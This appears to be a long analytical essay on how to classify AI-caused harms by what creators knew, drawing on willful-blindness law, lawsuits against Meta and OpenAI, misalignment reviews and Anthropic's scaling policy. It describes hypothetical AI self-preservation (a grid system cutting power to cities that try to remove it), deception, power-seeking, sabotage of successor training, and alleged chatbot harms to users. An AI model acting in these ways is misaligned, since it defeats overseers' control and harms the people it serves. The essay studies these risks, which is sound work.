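US courts treat some people who avoid learning a fact as if they had known it, under a doctrine called willful blindness. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent dispute over a deep fryer.

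In 1997, the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Because Pentalpha bought it in Hong Kong, the fryer had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that the design was a copy, and he didn't find SEB's patent. Pentalpha's chief executive held many US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack the markings. The judges could think of no reason to hide the copying from the lawyer except to make a later denial plausible.

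The Supreme Court ruled that willful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court thought such a person could almost be said to know the fact. It rejected the lower court's weaker standard, deliberate indifference to a known risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the ruling was the first in which the Court accepted proof of willful blindness in place of actual knowledge.

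Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, writing that "willful blindness is not knowledge". He also doubted that the two are always equally blameworthy. For example, a defence lawyer who avoids finding out that a client is lying may be less culpable than one who knowingly arranges the lie. Kennedy suggested that blame might depend on the person's reasons for remaining ignorant.

A company that was willfully blind in the Supreme Court's sense would belong in Type 4, because anyone who thinks a serious harm is highly probable expects a substantial risk. Type 4 is easier to satisfy than the legal test. A company that sees a 10 percent chance of disaster doesn't think disaster is highly probable, but it may still expect a substantial risk, and Type 4 doesn't require it to avoid learning more.

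The loophole benefits companies that stop looking for harm before they suspect any. Suppose one chatbot company pays researchers to study its teenage users' moods, and they find that the heaviest users are becoming depressed. A rival with a similar product measures only how long people use it. If both companies carry on and cause the same harm, the one that did the research is willfully indifferent, while its rival falls under Type 3.

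Under the tree, a company can therefore avoid being classed as willfully indifferent by not looking for harm. A criminal court could at least find the rival negligent if its failure to notice the danger was serious enough. To identify such negligence, the tree would need another question within Type 3, about what the creators would have expected if they had taken reasonable care. Critch and Russell's proposal that large companies keep records of users' well-being would also help, because a company that had to collect this information could not easily remain unaware of the danger.

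### What a company knows

Pentalpha's case was simple in one respect because the chief executive himself decided what to tell the lawyer. Nobody had to ask whether he had heard what his staff knew. The *Model Penal Code* counts a corporation as a "person" where relevant, but a corporation has no mind of its own, and its employees may disagree.

Under one approach, a company knows whatever any employee learns at work. A large AI company employs people with almost every opinion about the dangers of AI, so this standard would treat it as having expected every disaster that any of them predicted, and nearly every harm it caused would be Type 4. Some US courts have even combined what different employees knew. For example, if one analyst knew that teenagers used an app after midnight and another knew that heavy users were falling ill from lack of sleep, the company would count as knowing that its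 app was making teenagers ill, even if nobody working there had made the connection.

California takes a narrower approach to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish a defendant. Plaintiffs must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. When the defendant is a company, the evidence must also implicate an officer, a director or a "managing agent", roughly someone with real power over company policy. In May 2026, a Los Angeles Superior Court judge agreed in *Joy Slagel vs Liberty Mutual Insurance Company et al* that a punitive award against an insurer should not stand, partly because there was no evidence of misconduct by a managing agent.

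The California rule is close to how Critch and Russell seem to treat X-corp, where the complaints reached people who could have changed the product. It also fits the purpose of Type 4, which is to identify companies that won't stop on their own.

This approach is weak because directors can make it hard for bad news to reach them. Directors who discourage reports because they already suspect what the reports would contain are close to willful blindness. But if they do so only because they dislike long meetings, their ignorance may be genuine, and an investigator who counts only what the directors knew would put the company in Type 3.

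### Social media companies and young users

Thousands of people, school districts and local governments in the US have sued social media companies, alleging that the companies knowingly tried to addict children and so contributed to anxiety, depression and suicide. The plaintiffs blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people and say they have worked to make the platforms safe, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Some of these features involve little AI, but Critch and Russell meant their tree to cover algorithms more broadly.

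The best-known evidence of what people inside Meta knew became public in September 2021, long before any trial, when the Wall Street Journal published internal slides by researchers at Instagram, which Meta owns. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on most of the other topics in the research, girls more often said Instagram helped. The slides prove that some employees had evidence of harm, but not, by themselves, how large a risk the company's leaders expected.

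A 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., brought the first of the Los Angeles cases to reach a jury. She said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. It also found that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, Fortune (2026) reported. The jurors awarded her $3 million in compensation and made Meta responsible for 70 percent of it, according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026). The total rose to $6 million after they heard further evidence on punitive damages.

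The negligence finding alone doesn't establish the type. A company can be negligent without noticing a danger, which would be Type 3, and a civil jury doesn't need to find the gross deviation that a criminal court would look for. The basis for the extra $3 million is more informative. News reports described it as a finding of malice, which in California can mean either intent to injure or despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. The second meaning is very close to Type 4 because conscious disregard requires awareness of the danger. However, the jurors answered a single question about "malice, oppression, or fraud", which doesn't show which of these they had in mind.

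In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict and said there was ample evidence for it and for the punitive damages (MLex, *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict*, 2026). She also rejected the companies' arguments that they were protected by the First Amendment and Section 230, a law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. She wrote that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (The American Bazaar, 2026).

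Meta and YouTube had both appealed the jury verdict by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), and there seems to have been no decision by early December. If they win on free speech or Section 230 grounds, they will escape liability without a ruling on what they knew, so a taxonomy of responsibility could still put them in Type 4 on the same evidence.

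The plaintiffs' broadest allegation fits Type 4 less well than the verdict does. If a company tried to addict children, and addiction is itself a harm, then the company intended harm, and the tree would classify it as criminal weaponization, the category that also covers terrorists. It is more natural to say that the company wanted children to spend more time on its platform and accepted their depression as a side effect. But if the company gains that time through compulsive use, the compulsion is a means to its goal, and defenders of double effect consider a harm intended when it is used as a means. Investigators would have to decide whether compulsive use is harmful in itself or only because of what it leads to.

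K.G.M.'s injuries aren't a harm to a whole society either, and one trial can't establish how many other people the same features injured. Later cases might have helped, but Hindustan Times' *Meta reaches settlement in Mississippi teen's social media addiction lawsuit* reports that by the end of October, the next two teenagers' cases chosen for trial had been settled or withdrawn, and a school district had settled with all the companies it sued. In another Los Angeles case, two teenagers settled with Meta around the start of the trial and with Snap, the last remaining defendant, in early November.

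Meta also reached settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory in August, as The Korea Times reported. The size of a settlement may reflect how much a company fears a jury, but it isn't a finding about the company's state of mind. A New Mexico jury did make a relevant finding in March, when it decided that Meta had put profit ahead of its users' safety and penalised it $375 million, according to Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. (A separate $25 billion penalty in New Mexico concerned what Meta told users about privacy and hate speech, so it has no bearing on harm to children.)

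### Suits against chatbot makers

In 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts", and have produced logs of the conversations. OpenAI denies the allegations. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company argued that if anything could be called the cause of Adam's injuries, it was at least partly his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product.

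"Unforeseeable" is the most important of these terms for choosing between Type 3 and Type 4. If OpenAI could not have foreseen that a teenager would use ChatGPT in this way, it could hardly have expected the risk. "Unauthorized" suggests that OpenAI did foresee the use, since a company that forbids a use has usually thought of it. But OpenAI could have foreseen that some users might discuss suicide without expecting ChatGPT to make their situation worse.

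The logs are strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but they don't show what anyone at OpenAI expected when the company released the model. To prove that, the parents would need test results, internal messages or testimony from people who could have delayed the release or changed the product. No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's responsibility for Adam's death by early December 2026.

The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, filed a similar suit in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT drew their son from Stoic philosophy into nihilism over three months, although it had information that he was 15. They say he asked it directly about ending his life in late March and died 23 days later. The family accuses OpenAI of failing to intervene although it had the technical means to flag dangerous conversations, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of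 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reported that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to maximise engagement.

Automatic flagging makes it even harder to say what a company knows. A program might mark thousands of conversations as dangerous without any employee reading them, so nobody at the company would know about a particular child. But managers who had seen the totals would know that such conversations were common, and Type 4 requires only that they expected a risk to society, not that they knew who would be hurt.

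In another October suit, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o model planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication over about 25 days and urged her to keep the plan from her doctors. She died in February 2026. Their lawyers rely partly on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Under the Spec, users can't override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less authority. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

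This is evidence that OpenAI could have done more and that somebody there had thought about medical advice, but not yet that the company expected people to die. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model it has since discontinued. It had not answered the allegations in court when the suit was reported. Critics of GPT-4o thought it too agreeable, and the company removed it from its consumer app the day after Wan died.

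A taxonomy based on the AI's behaviour would class the model's being too agreeable as misalignment if OpenAI did not intend it. In the lawsuits, the same behaviour is a product defect, and the lawyers want to know what the people who sold the product had been told.

A family can win without answering that question. In many US states, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT either failed to recognise the threat in the gunman's conversations or was never properly designed to do so. Neither claim requires anyone at OpenAI to have expected the shooting. By contrast, parents who sued Google in November over its Gemini chatbot allege that the company rushed the chatbot into schools despite known risks, according to UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged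 harm to teenagers' mental health*. If they could prove this, and Google expected the risk to be substantial and widespread, the case would be Type 4.

As of 1 December 2026, the families suing OpenAI did not yet know whether the law could hold it responsible, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported. It would be premature to assign these cases to either type until a court has tested the families' evidence.

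### Evidence of what the creators expected

The most useful evidence for separating Type 3 from Type 4 is a dated record that someone with the power to stop or change a product knew of a substantial risk before deciding to continue. It might be a test result with a director's reply, or the minutes of a meeting at which managers rejected a safer design. An engineer's unread memo is weaker evidence, and the severity of the harm is weaker still, because a careful company can also cause severe harm by accident.

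The dates matter because a case can change type while the product stays the same. A company might release a chatbot in January after careful testing, receive convincing reports of harm in June, and leave it unchanged until December. The injuries before June would be Type 3, and most of those afterwards would be Type 4. Investigators should therefore classify each decision to release or keep selling a product, instead of giving the product a single type.

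Company insiders can have this evidence before the harm occurs, but outsiders usually have to wait for a leak or a lawsuit. The Instagram slides became public about two years after the researchers wrote them, and the Los Angeles verdict came four and a half years after that. Lawyers can demand internal documents before trial, but much of what they obtain may stay confidential, and a settlement can keep witnesses from testifying publicly. Snap's settlement spared its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, from testifying, according to UA.News.

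A regulator that has to choose a remedy early will rarely know whether a company is mistaken or indifferent. It could require the company to measure harm to its users, send the results to a named executive and record what that executive decides. A company that had made an honest mistake would then have the information to correct it. An indifferent company could still ignore the results, but an outside inspector could discover this from the record within months instead of years.

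## Where misalignment scenarios fall among the six types

Critch and Russell have no type for misaligned AI. They say that Types 2 to 6 depend partly on whether the technology serves its creators' intentions well, but none of their five questions is about this. An investigator who knows who built a system, and what its builders expected and wanted, can choose a type without finding out whether the system was misaligned.

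### Alignment under "worse than expected"

Critch and Russell discuss alignment under Type 3, as a problem of single/single delegation. The system may fail its user through deception, racketeering (creating problems that make the user depend on it) or self-preservation. Racketeering could mean making the user less capable or raising other people's expectations of the user. For example, an email assistant might write such long and charming replies that the user's colleagues are offended by anything shorter. A system can also preserve itself by using deception or racketeering to stop the user from switching it off.

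None of this requires the system to understand people. Some AI systems are "model-free", meaning they repeat whatever earned rewards in the past without using an internal picture of the world. Critch and Russell point out that even these systems can learn to control things they can't observe directly. So the email helper could learn to make its users anxious without representing anxiety. Critch and Russell mention laws against false advertising and racketeering, which limit free speech to protect people from manipulation, as precedents for dealing with such behaviour.

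Critch and Russell's examples put misaligned systems under three of the six types. Type 3 is a natural place to discuss misalignment, which is unintended by definition, as are the harms in Type 3. But people can foresee a harm they don't intend. The treaty mediator and X-corp's software both learn racketeering, but the mediator's case is Type 3 and X-corp's is Type 4, because X-corp's managers carried on after employees complained. Critch and Russell also describe the companies' objectives in the Production Web, a Type 1 story, as misaligned.

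### Sorting the same stories by what the AI does

Alignment researchers have mostly sorted catastrophes by how the AI system goes wrong. In 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven well-known stories of AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals people would not want end up making the world's most important decisions. They found that three variables were enough to tell the stories apart: whether AI improves suddenly or gradually, whether one system takes over or many, and what is wrong with the systems' goals. The goals can be wrong because developers trained the system on a bad objective, or because the system acquired an objective other than the one they trained it on.

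In this scheme, the Production Web is a gradual takeover by many systems with a badly chosen training objective. Clarke and Martin compared it with two stories by Christiano in which developers train AI on human approval or on measures such as reported crime. Those systems have to keep the world looking good to people, at least until they can tamper with the measurements. Systems that only maximize production don't have to do this, so Clarke and Martin thought humanity would lose control sooner and that extinction was the only likely ending.

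They also expected more small and medium-sized accidents, since the training does less to discourage them. They reasoned that competition between companies would then have to be very intense to explain why nobody stopped. Competition is only a background variable in their scheme, but if a worse objective produces more early accidents, those accidents affect responsibility by warning the developers. A company that carries on after several serious accidents can hardly say it expected no substantial risk. So a crudely misaligned system is more likely to end up in Type 4 than a subtly misaligned one, provided that news of the accidents reaches the people in charge.

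A year later, members of DeepMind's AGI safety team reviewed the published arguments about how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) They sorted the arguments by technical cause and then by the path from that cause to catastrophe.

One technical cause is *specification gaming*, in which the developers' feedback during training rewards the wrong behaviour. For example, the hospital system learned to reduce shortage reports because its developers rewarded it for fewer reports. The other is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system meets situations that its training didn't cover and competently pursues a goal that its developers didn't intend. Both causes can be present in the same system. The team counted feedback as good only if it rewarded exactly what a competent and well-motivated AI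 would do. They acknowledged that, under this definition, a single piece of bad feedback among millions would make a failure count as specification gaming, even if that feedback had no effect.

The team distinguished two paths to catastrophe. In the first, a system with a goal its designers didn't intend seeks power, because power is useful for almost any goal. In the second, the danger comes from complicated interactions between many systems that people depend on and can't easily stop using. The Production Web follows the second path, with specification gaming as its cause. The team found no published story that reached this path through goal misgeneralization, and left that part of its table empty. Five of the arguments it reviewed combined specification gaming and goal misgeneralization with a power-seeking system.

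The team deliberately left out catastrophes caused by people's poor decisions about how to use AI. A commenter replied that releasing a powerful system built to maximize one simple measure would be a very poor human decision. This is a fair point, because in every story the team reviewed, somebody has to choose the feedback, approve the tests and release the system. In effect, the team left out the question of whether those people should have known better.

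Both reviews are now mainly of historical interest. Some of the DeepMind researchers later co-wrote Shah and colleagues' 2025 paper, which no longer treats interacting systems as a path that misalignment can take. It has a separate area for structural risks, where the Production Web would probably belong if each company's software did roughly what its owners asked.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. The dimensions include intent, the number of agents, and whether the danger comes from people or AI. They separate sudden from gradual loss of control. In a sudden loss of control, one capable AI system causes the catastrophe, intentionally or not. A gradual loss of control is unintentional and involves many agents. Chin cites the 2010 flash crash as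 a historical precedent for the gradual kind, and Critch and Russell also used it as an example of diffusion of responsibility.

Chin mentions the six types but does not classify risks by what the creators knew. Environmental damage from data centres therefore counts as unintentional, like an accident that nobody foresaw. But data centre owners presumably know how much electricity they use, and Critch and Russell list pollution and resource depletion as examples of willful indifference.

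### One system under all six types

A hypothetical AI system runs electricity grids. Its developers trained it to balance supply and demand, and their feedback was accurate, but it instead learned the goal of staying in control of the grids. Both goals led to the same behaviour during training, because operators quickly replaced any system that allowed blackouts. The system behaves well in tests for the same reason. Once it is running the grids of forty countries, it stops obeying the operators and cuts off power to any city whose engineers try to remove it, killing millions of people during the winter.

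The DeepMind team would classify this as goal misgeneralization leading to power-seeking, regardless of who built the system. Under the accountability-based tree, the same system could belong to any of the six types.

| Who created the system, and what they expected | Type | A remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A university published a planning method, a start-up published control software, and volunteers combined them without anyone being in charge | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | An institution that watches for dangerous combinations of publicly available software |
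| Three engineers built a prototype for one village and put it online, and utilities around the world copied it | Type 2: bigger than expected | A limit on how many places can run the prototype |
| A company sold it worldwide after a year of tests that found nothing wrong | Type 3: worse than expected | Tests that can expose a system that behaves well only during tests |
| A company sold it worldwide after its safety team told the directors that there was a 10 percent chance it would resist being switched off | Type 4: willful indifference | A regulator with the power to stop the sale |
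| An extremist group sold it to utilities in the hope that it would seize the grids and destroy industrial society | Type 5: criminal weaponization | Police investigations, and checks on who is supplying the utilities |
| An army secretly supplied it to an enemy's utilities in the hope that it would black out the enemy's cities | Type 6: state weaponization | An arms-control agreement with inspections |

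The directors in the Type 4 case did not want anyone to die. The only difference between them and the directors in the Type 3 case is that they had received one report.

The extremists hoped that their system would seize the grids, and it did. Since misalignment has to be unintended, their system is not misaligned, although it is an exact copy of one that is. The army's system is misaligned only if it does something the army didn't want, such as spreading to the army's own country. So even with an agent-centric taxonomy, you can't classify a system without knowing what somebody intended, which is one of the facts that an accountability-based taxonomy includes.

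### Do public warnings turn mistakes into willful indifference?

In the traditional misalignment story, developers wrongly believe their system is safe, which puts it in the Type 3 row of the table. But the leading developers now say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. If one of their systems did so, the argument goes, they could not claim that the outcome was worse than they had expected. They expected a substantial risk and went ahead, though they didn't want the harm. Misalignment disasters would therefore move from Type 3 to Type 4.

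The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, which the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed in May 2023. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Critch and Russell cite the statement at the beginning of their paper, published a few weeks later, as a sign that people should take catastrophic risk seriously. They do not ask how the signatories would answer Question 3.

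Question 3 is whether the creators expect this particular technology to pose a substantial risk. The statement is weak evidence of that because it concerns AI in general. A chief executive might fear what AI will be able to do in ten years, or what a rival is building, and still think that the model the company is about to release is harmless.

Company policies are more specific. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the company describes as including threats to human existence. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 lists abilities that would call for stronger precautions. One entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and hide what they are doing. According to the policy, such a system might commit sabotage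 that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Such sabotage is most likely to happen first inside AI companies, where a system could interfere with the training of its successors.

That closely matches the misaligned system in the traditional story, and a developer wrote it before any such disaster. After such a catastrophe, the company could not say that nobody had thought of it. But foreseeing that something is possible is different from expecting a substantial risk of it. Anthropic also wrote that it expected to still be able to argue strongly that its systems would not carry out such sabotage, though it could not guarantee this because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

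### The changed pledge to pause

The February version of the policy also changed what Anthropic promised to do about the risk. The first version, from 2023, set levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped this pledge in favour of more flexible responses.

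The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone, but it has made some commitments that apply if it is confident its competitors are doing the same. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". By late May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

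The change strengthens the argument for Type 4. Under the old pledge, a developer that found its safeguards inadequate was supposed to stop, so continuing implied that it considered them adequate. If it then caused a disaster, it had either broken its promise or made a mistake. Without the pledge, the developer could decide that its safeguards fell short of its own recommendations and still continue, for reasons it had announced in advance.

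A policy change shows what the company might do in future, but it is not the release of a dangerous system. A catastrophe would still have to be traced to a decision about a particular model. Developers also have two replies to the charge that such a decision would be willful indifference.

### Has the developer made the risk small enough?

A developer can say that it started with a dangerous technology and reduced the risk until it was no longer substantial. If the developer sincerely believed this and was wrong, the case is Type 3. The reply is good in principle. Nuclear engineers know that a reactor can melt down, but an engineer who thinks the safety systems have made a meltdown extremely unlikely doesn't expect one.

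The reply is less convincing when the developer can't tell how large the remaining risk is. Anthropic (2026), in a post explaining the new policy, described this problem for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests weren't enough for a strong argument that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

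Question 3 allows only "yes" or "no", even for a developer that is unsure whether its model is dangerous. Someone who fires a gun at a crowd without knowing whether it is loaded takes a substantial risk, and the lack of proof that it was loaded would not excuse them. By the same reasoning, a developer that thinks there is a serious chance that its model is dangerous should answer "yes". However, the comparison is too harsh if the developer takes precautions that would work even if the model were dangerous. Anthropic says that it applied the stricter safeguards in its ambiguous cases. An investigator would then have to ask how much risk the company thought remained after the safeguards, which might be much less than the risk described in a policy document.

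The classification also depends on which kind of harm the company expected. Suppose a company expects criminals to use its model to make a weapon, and releases it anyway. The criminals never succeed, but the model turns out to be a deceptive power-seeker, which nobody at the company had suspected, and it kills people. Read literally, Question 3 puts this disaster in Type 4, because the company expected its technology to pose *a* substantial risk. Yet the company was not indifferent to the danger that killed people, since it didn't know about it. The classification is fairer if the investigator asks whether the company expected the kind of harm that actually occurred. On this reading, a developer's warnings about bioweapons do not move a misalignment disaster out of Type 3.

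### Would a less careful rival do worse?

The other reply is that the risk is substantial, but stopping would make the world more dangerous. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

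A made-up example shows what has to be true for this to work. Suppose that a reckless company's AI has an 8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a careful company's AI has a 3 percent chance. If the careful company drops out and nothing else changes, the total risk is 8 percent. If it stays in, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

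1 − (0.97 × 0.92) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percent. A second source of danger has made things worse, even though it is the safer of the two. For the careful company to do any good, its presence has to make the reckless company safer, for instance through research that both can use or by helping to bring about stricter laws. It would break even if it reduced the reckless company's risk from 8 percent to about 5 percent. Or it could take away so many of the reckless company's customers and researchers that the reckless company never finishes its system.

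Either of these could happen. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and that the policy's principles helped inform early laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a careful company can also make its rivals hurry, which the example leaves out. If the reckless company cut its testing short to keep up, its risk might rise above 8 percent. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say which is larger, and each developer has a financial reason to believe its own presence helps.

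Even if the reply is correct, the careful company would still count as willfully indifferent, because the tree has no criterion for whether a risk was justified. The same applies to the health ministry that used a risky system in an epidemic.

Competition between developers doesn't move the case to Type 1, though a company might also argue that it does. Question 1 is about who created the technology that did the harm. If one company trained the model that seized the electricity grids, that company is primarily accountable for creating it, even though, as Anthropic writes, the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on the actions of many developers.

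The reply about rivals does help in choosing a remedy. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single AI company could slow down unless regulators were involved. If they are right, a new pledge by one company would achieve little, and governments need to be able to stop all the leading developers at once. This is also the usual remedy for Type 4. A regulator could accept a company's explanation for continuing and still conclude that the company should not decide alone.

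The argument from public warnings therefore moves some, but not all, misalignment disasters to Type 4. A case should move if the people who decided to release a system expected a substantial risk that that particular system would escape control despite their precautions. A general statement about extinction isn't enough to show this. Anthropic has promised to publish "Risk Reports" every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. The reports are meant to explain whether the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If a report gave a numerical estimate of the risk of losing control of a model, and the model later caused such a disaster, investigators would have a dated record of what its creators expected.

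A competitor that published nothing would be harder to place in Type 4, even if its directors were more worried. Investigators would have to find its internal emails, and until they did, the company that had been open about the danger would look worse.

### The fault that all six cases share

Moving the grid disaster from Type 3 to Type 4 changes who has to act, as the managers' warning did in the hospital case. The agent-centric reviews would miss this difference because they would treat both versions of the disaster as the same event.

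But the tree has an equally important gap, because engineers can't tell from the type what to repair. Suppose the grid system had learned to seize control because the developers' feedback was wrong, not because its goal failed to carry over from training to the real world. The developers would then have needed better feedback, rather than tests in unfamiliar situations. The company that found nothing wrong in a year of tests would be in Type 3 either way.

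The DeepMind researchers cared about such details because they suggest ways to detect the problem. One of them guessed, in the discussion of the review, that an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI was about 20 times more likely to involve explicit deception than not. If a system represents that its designers would object to what it is doing, researchers can try to extract this knowledge from it. A critic doubted that deception would take this form. He argued that training on human feedback already rewards systems for misleading people, so they might develop misleading habits without working out a plan, and researchers who looked for a plan could find nothing. The grid system would be the same type whoever is right, but the answer matters a great deal to someone designing a test for it.

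A technical repair can also be useful in more of the six cases than the table suggests. If someone had invented a reliable test for hidden power-seeking, the volunteers and the three engineers could have run it on their software, and the utilities could have run it on the systems that the extremists and the army were supplying. Only the directors in the Type 4 case already knew enough to stop. The tree classifies cases by what was special about the people involved, so it lists a different remedy for each type and tends to leave out one that would help in nearly all of them.

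The fault may also be present in products that were not involved in the disaster. If five other companies trained their systems in the same way, replacing one company's directors would leave those systems running. Fixing every system would still leave in place a board that had ignored one warning and might ignore the next. US authorities dealt with both problems after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. The aviation regulator grounded the planes until Boeing had changed the flight-control software, and prosecutors separately charged the company with conspiring to deceive the regulator about that software.

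## 2025: taxonomies that count the AI's own intent

The six types do not depend on what the AI system was trying to do. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a category for the AI's own intent. The paper covers *omnicide*, the killing of all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman wrote it for people who hear that AI could cause human extinction and ask, "But how?" They think people need some shared understanding that omnicide is plausible before they can prevent it, and that anyone who raises the subject alone may seem eccentric.

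The taxonomy sorts the deaths into five categories, each with a story: deaths that nobody intended, and deaths intended by states, by other institutions, by individuals or by an AI system.

| Category | How nearly everyone dies in the story |
|---|---|
| Unintentional | Robots win legal rights and take over most jobs and elected offices, and people starve as solar panels and machinery replace farmland |
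| Intentional, by states | Countries program drone fleets to retaliate whenever a rival crosses a "red line", and a series of small violations grows into a world war |
| Intentional, by institutions | A robotics company caught up in a war with governments releases a lethal pathogen, and keeps the vaccine for its staff and as a bargaining chip |
| Intentional, by individuals | Small groups who want humanity dead rehearse a worldwide attack in simulated worlds until they and their AI systems get it right |
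| Intentional, by AI | A social media AI gets hold of a more general AI, and the two win a war, build an economy that doesn't need people, and turn the survivors into building material and fuel |

Critch and Tsimerman write that each category calls for different preventive measures, but they don't propose any. They think most solutions involve a political choice between security and liberty, for AI systems as well as for people. Their taxonomy therefore only partly meets the standard Critch set with Russell, that a taxonomy should reveal new risks or suggest helpful interventions. It may alert a sceptical reader to a new danger, but it doesn't help anyone choose a remedy.

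### Less about the creators, more about the killers

The new categories are much coarser than the six types for cases where nobody meant to kill. If a company's product accidentally wiped out humanity, the case would count as unintentional whether the company had ignored its engineers' warnings or tested the product carefully, because there is no category for willful indifference.

The electricity-grid system that could belong to any of the six types shows how much this classification leaves out. If its blackouts killed nearly everyone, the army's version would go under states and the extremists' version under individuals. The other four versions would all go under AI if the system meant to kill, or under unintentional omnicide if it didn't, whether the system was released by volunteers, three engineers, an unlucky company or directors who had been warned.

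Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy separates a lone terrorist from a company that goes to war, whereas Critch and Russell's TASRA puts both under criminal weaponization. Critch and Tsimerman overstate this difference when they write that TASRA doesn't sort catastrophes by whether people helped to cause them, or by how many people did. TASRA first sorts risks by whether one unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology, which separates one group from many.

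The statement is true in a narrower sense. TASRA's question is about the number of groups, so the answer is "yes" for both a single programmer and a company of 10,000 people. It is also about the people who created the technology, who may not be the people who later used it to kill. TASRA assumes that people created the technology, so it has no category for a catastrophe that an AI system causes without them.

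### Why the AI comes last

An event can fit several of the five categories. To assign an event to only one, Critch and Tsimerman suggest using the first category it fits, in the order of the table. They don't explain the order, but it greatly affects the cases that involve AI.

Suppose a government orders its military AI to destroy an enemy's population. The AI was already planning to kill everyone on both sides, and the order gives it the weapons. Both the government and the AI intended to kill, but the case goes under states because the states category comes earlier in the taxonomy. If the AI had stolen the weapons a week before the order, the case would go under AI. The AI category therefore contains only events with no human intent to kill behind them.

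This order makes it harder for a government to blame its machines. But it also hides part of the problem, since a peace treaty between the two countries would have left the AI's plan in place. Counting only the cases under AI would underestimate how often AI systems had meant to kill. Investigators can avoid this by recording every category that fits. The taxonomy allows this, because the first-match rule is needed only to make the categories mutually exclusive.

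### Meaning to kill some people and killing nearly everyone

Hardly anyone in these stories wants humanity to die out. The leaders who program the drones want to look tough in negotiations, and the robotics company wants to protect its staff. Critch and Tsimerman still class both stories as intentional, because an intent to kill *some* people is enough for them if almost everyone dies as a result. Without this rule, only the stories about individuals and AI could count as intentional.

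They compare the rule to *transferred intent*, a legal doctrine. In the standard example, a gunman shoots at one person, misses and kills a bystander, and the law treats the bystander's death as an intentional killing. They give a broader example, writing that if one intentional murder causes a mass killing as collateral damage, the law considers the whole event mass murder.

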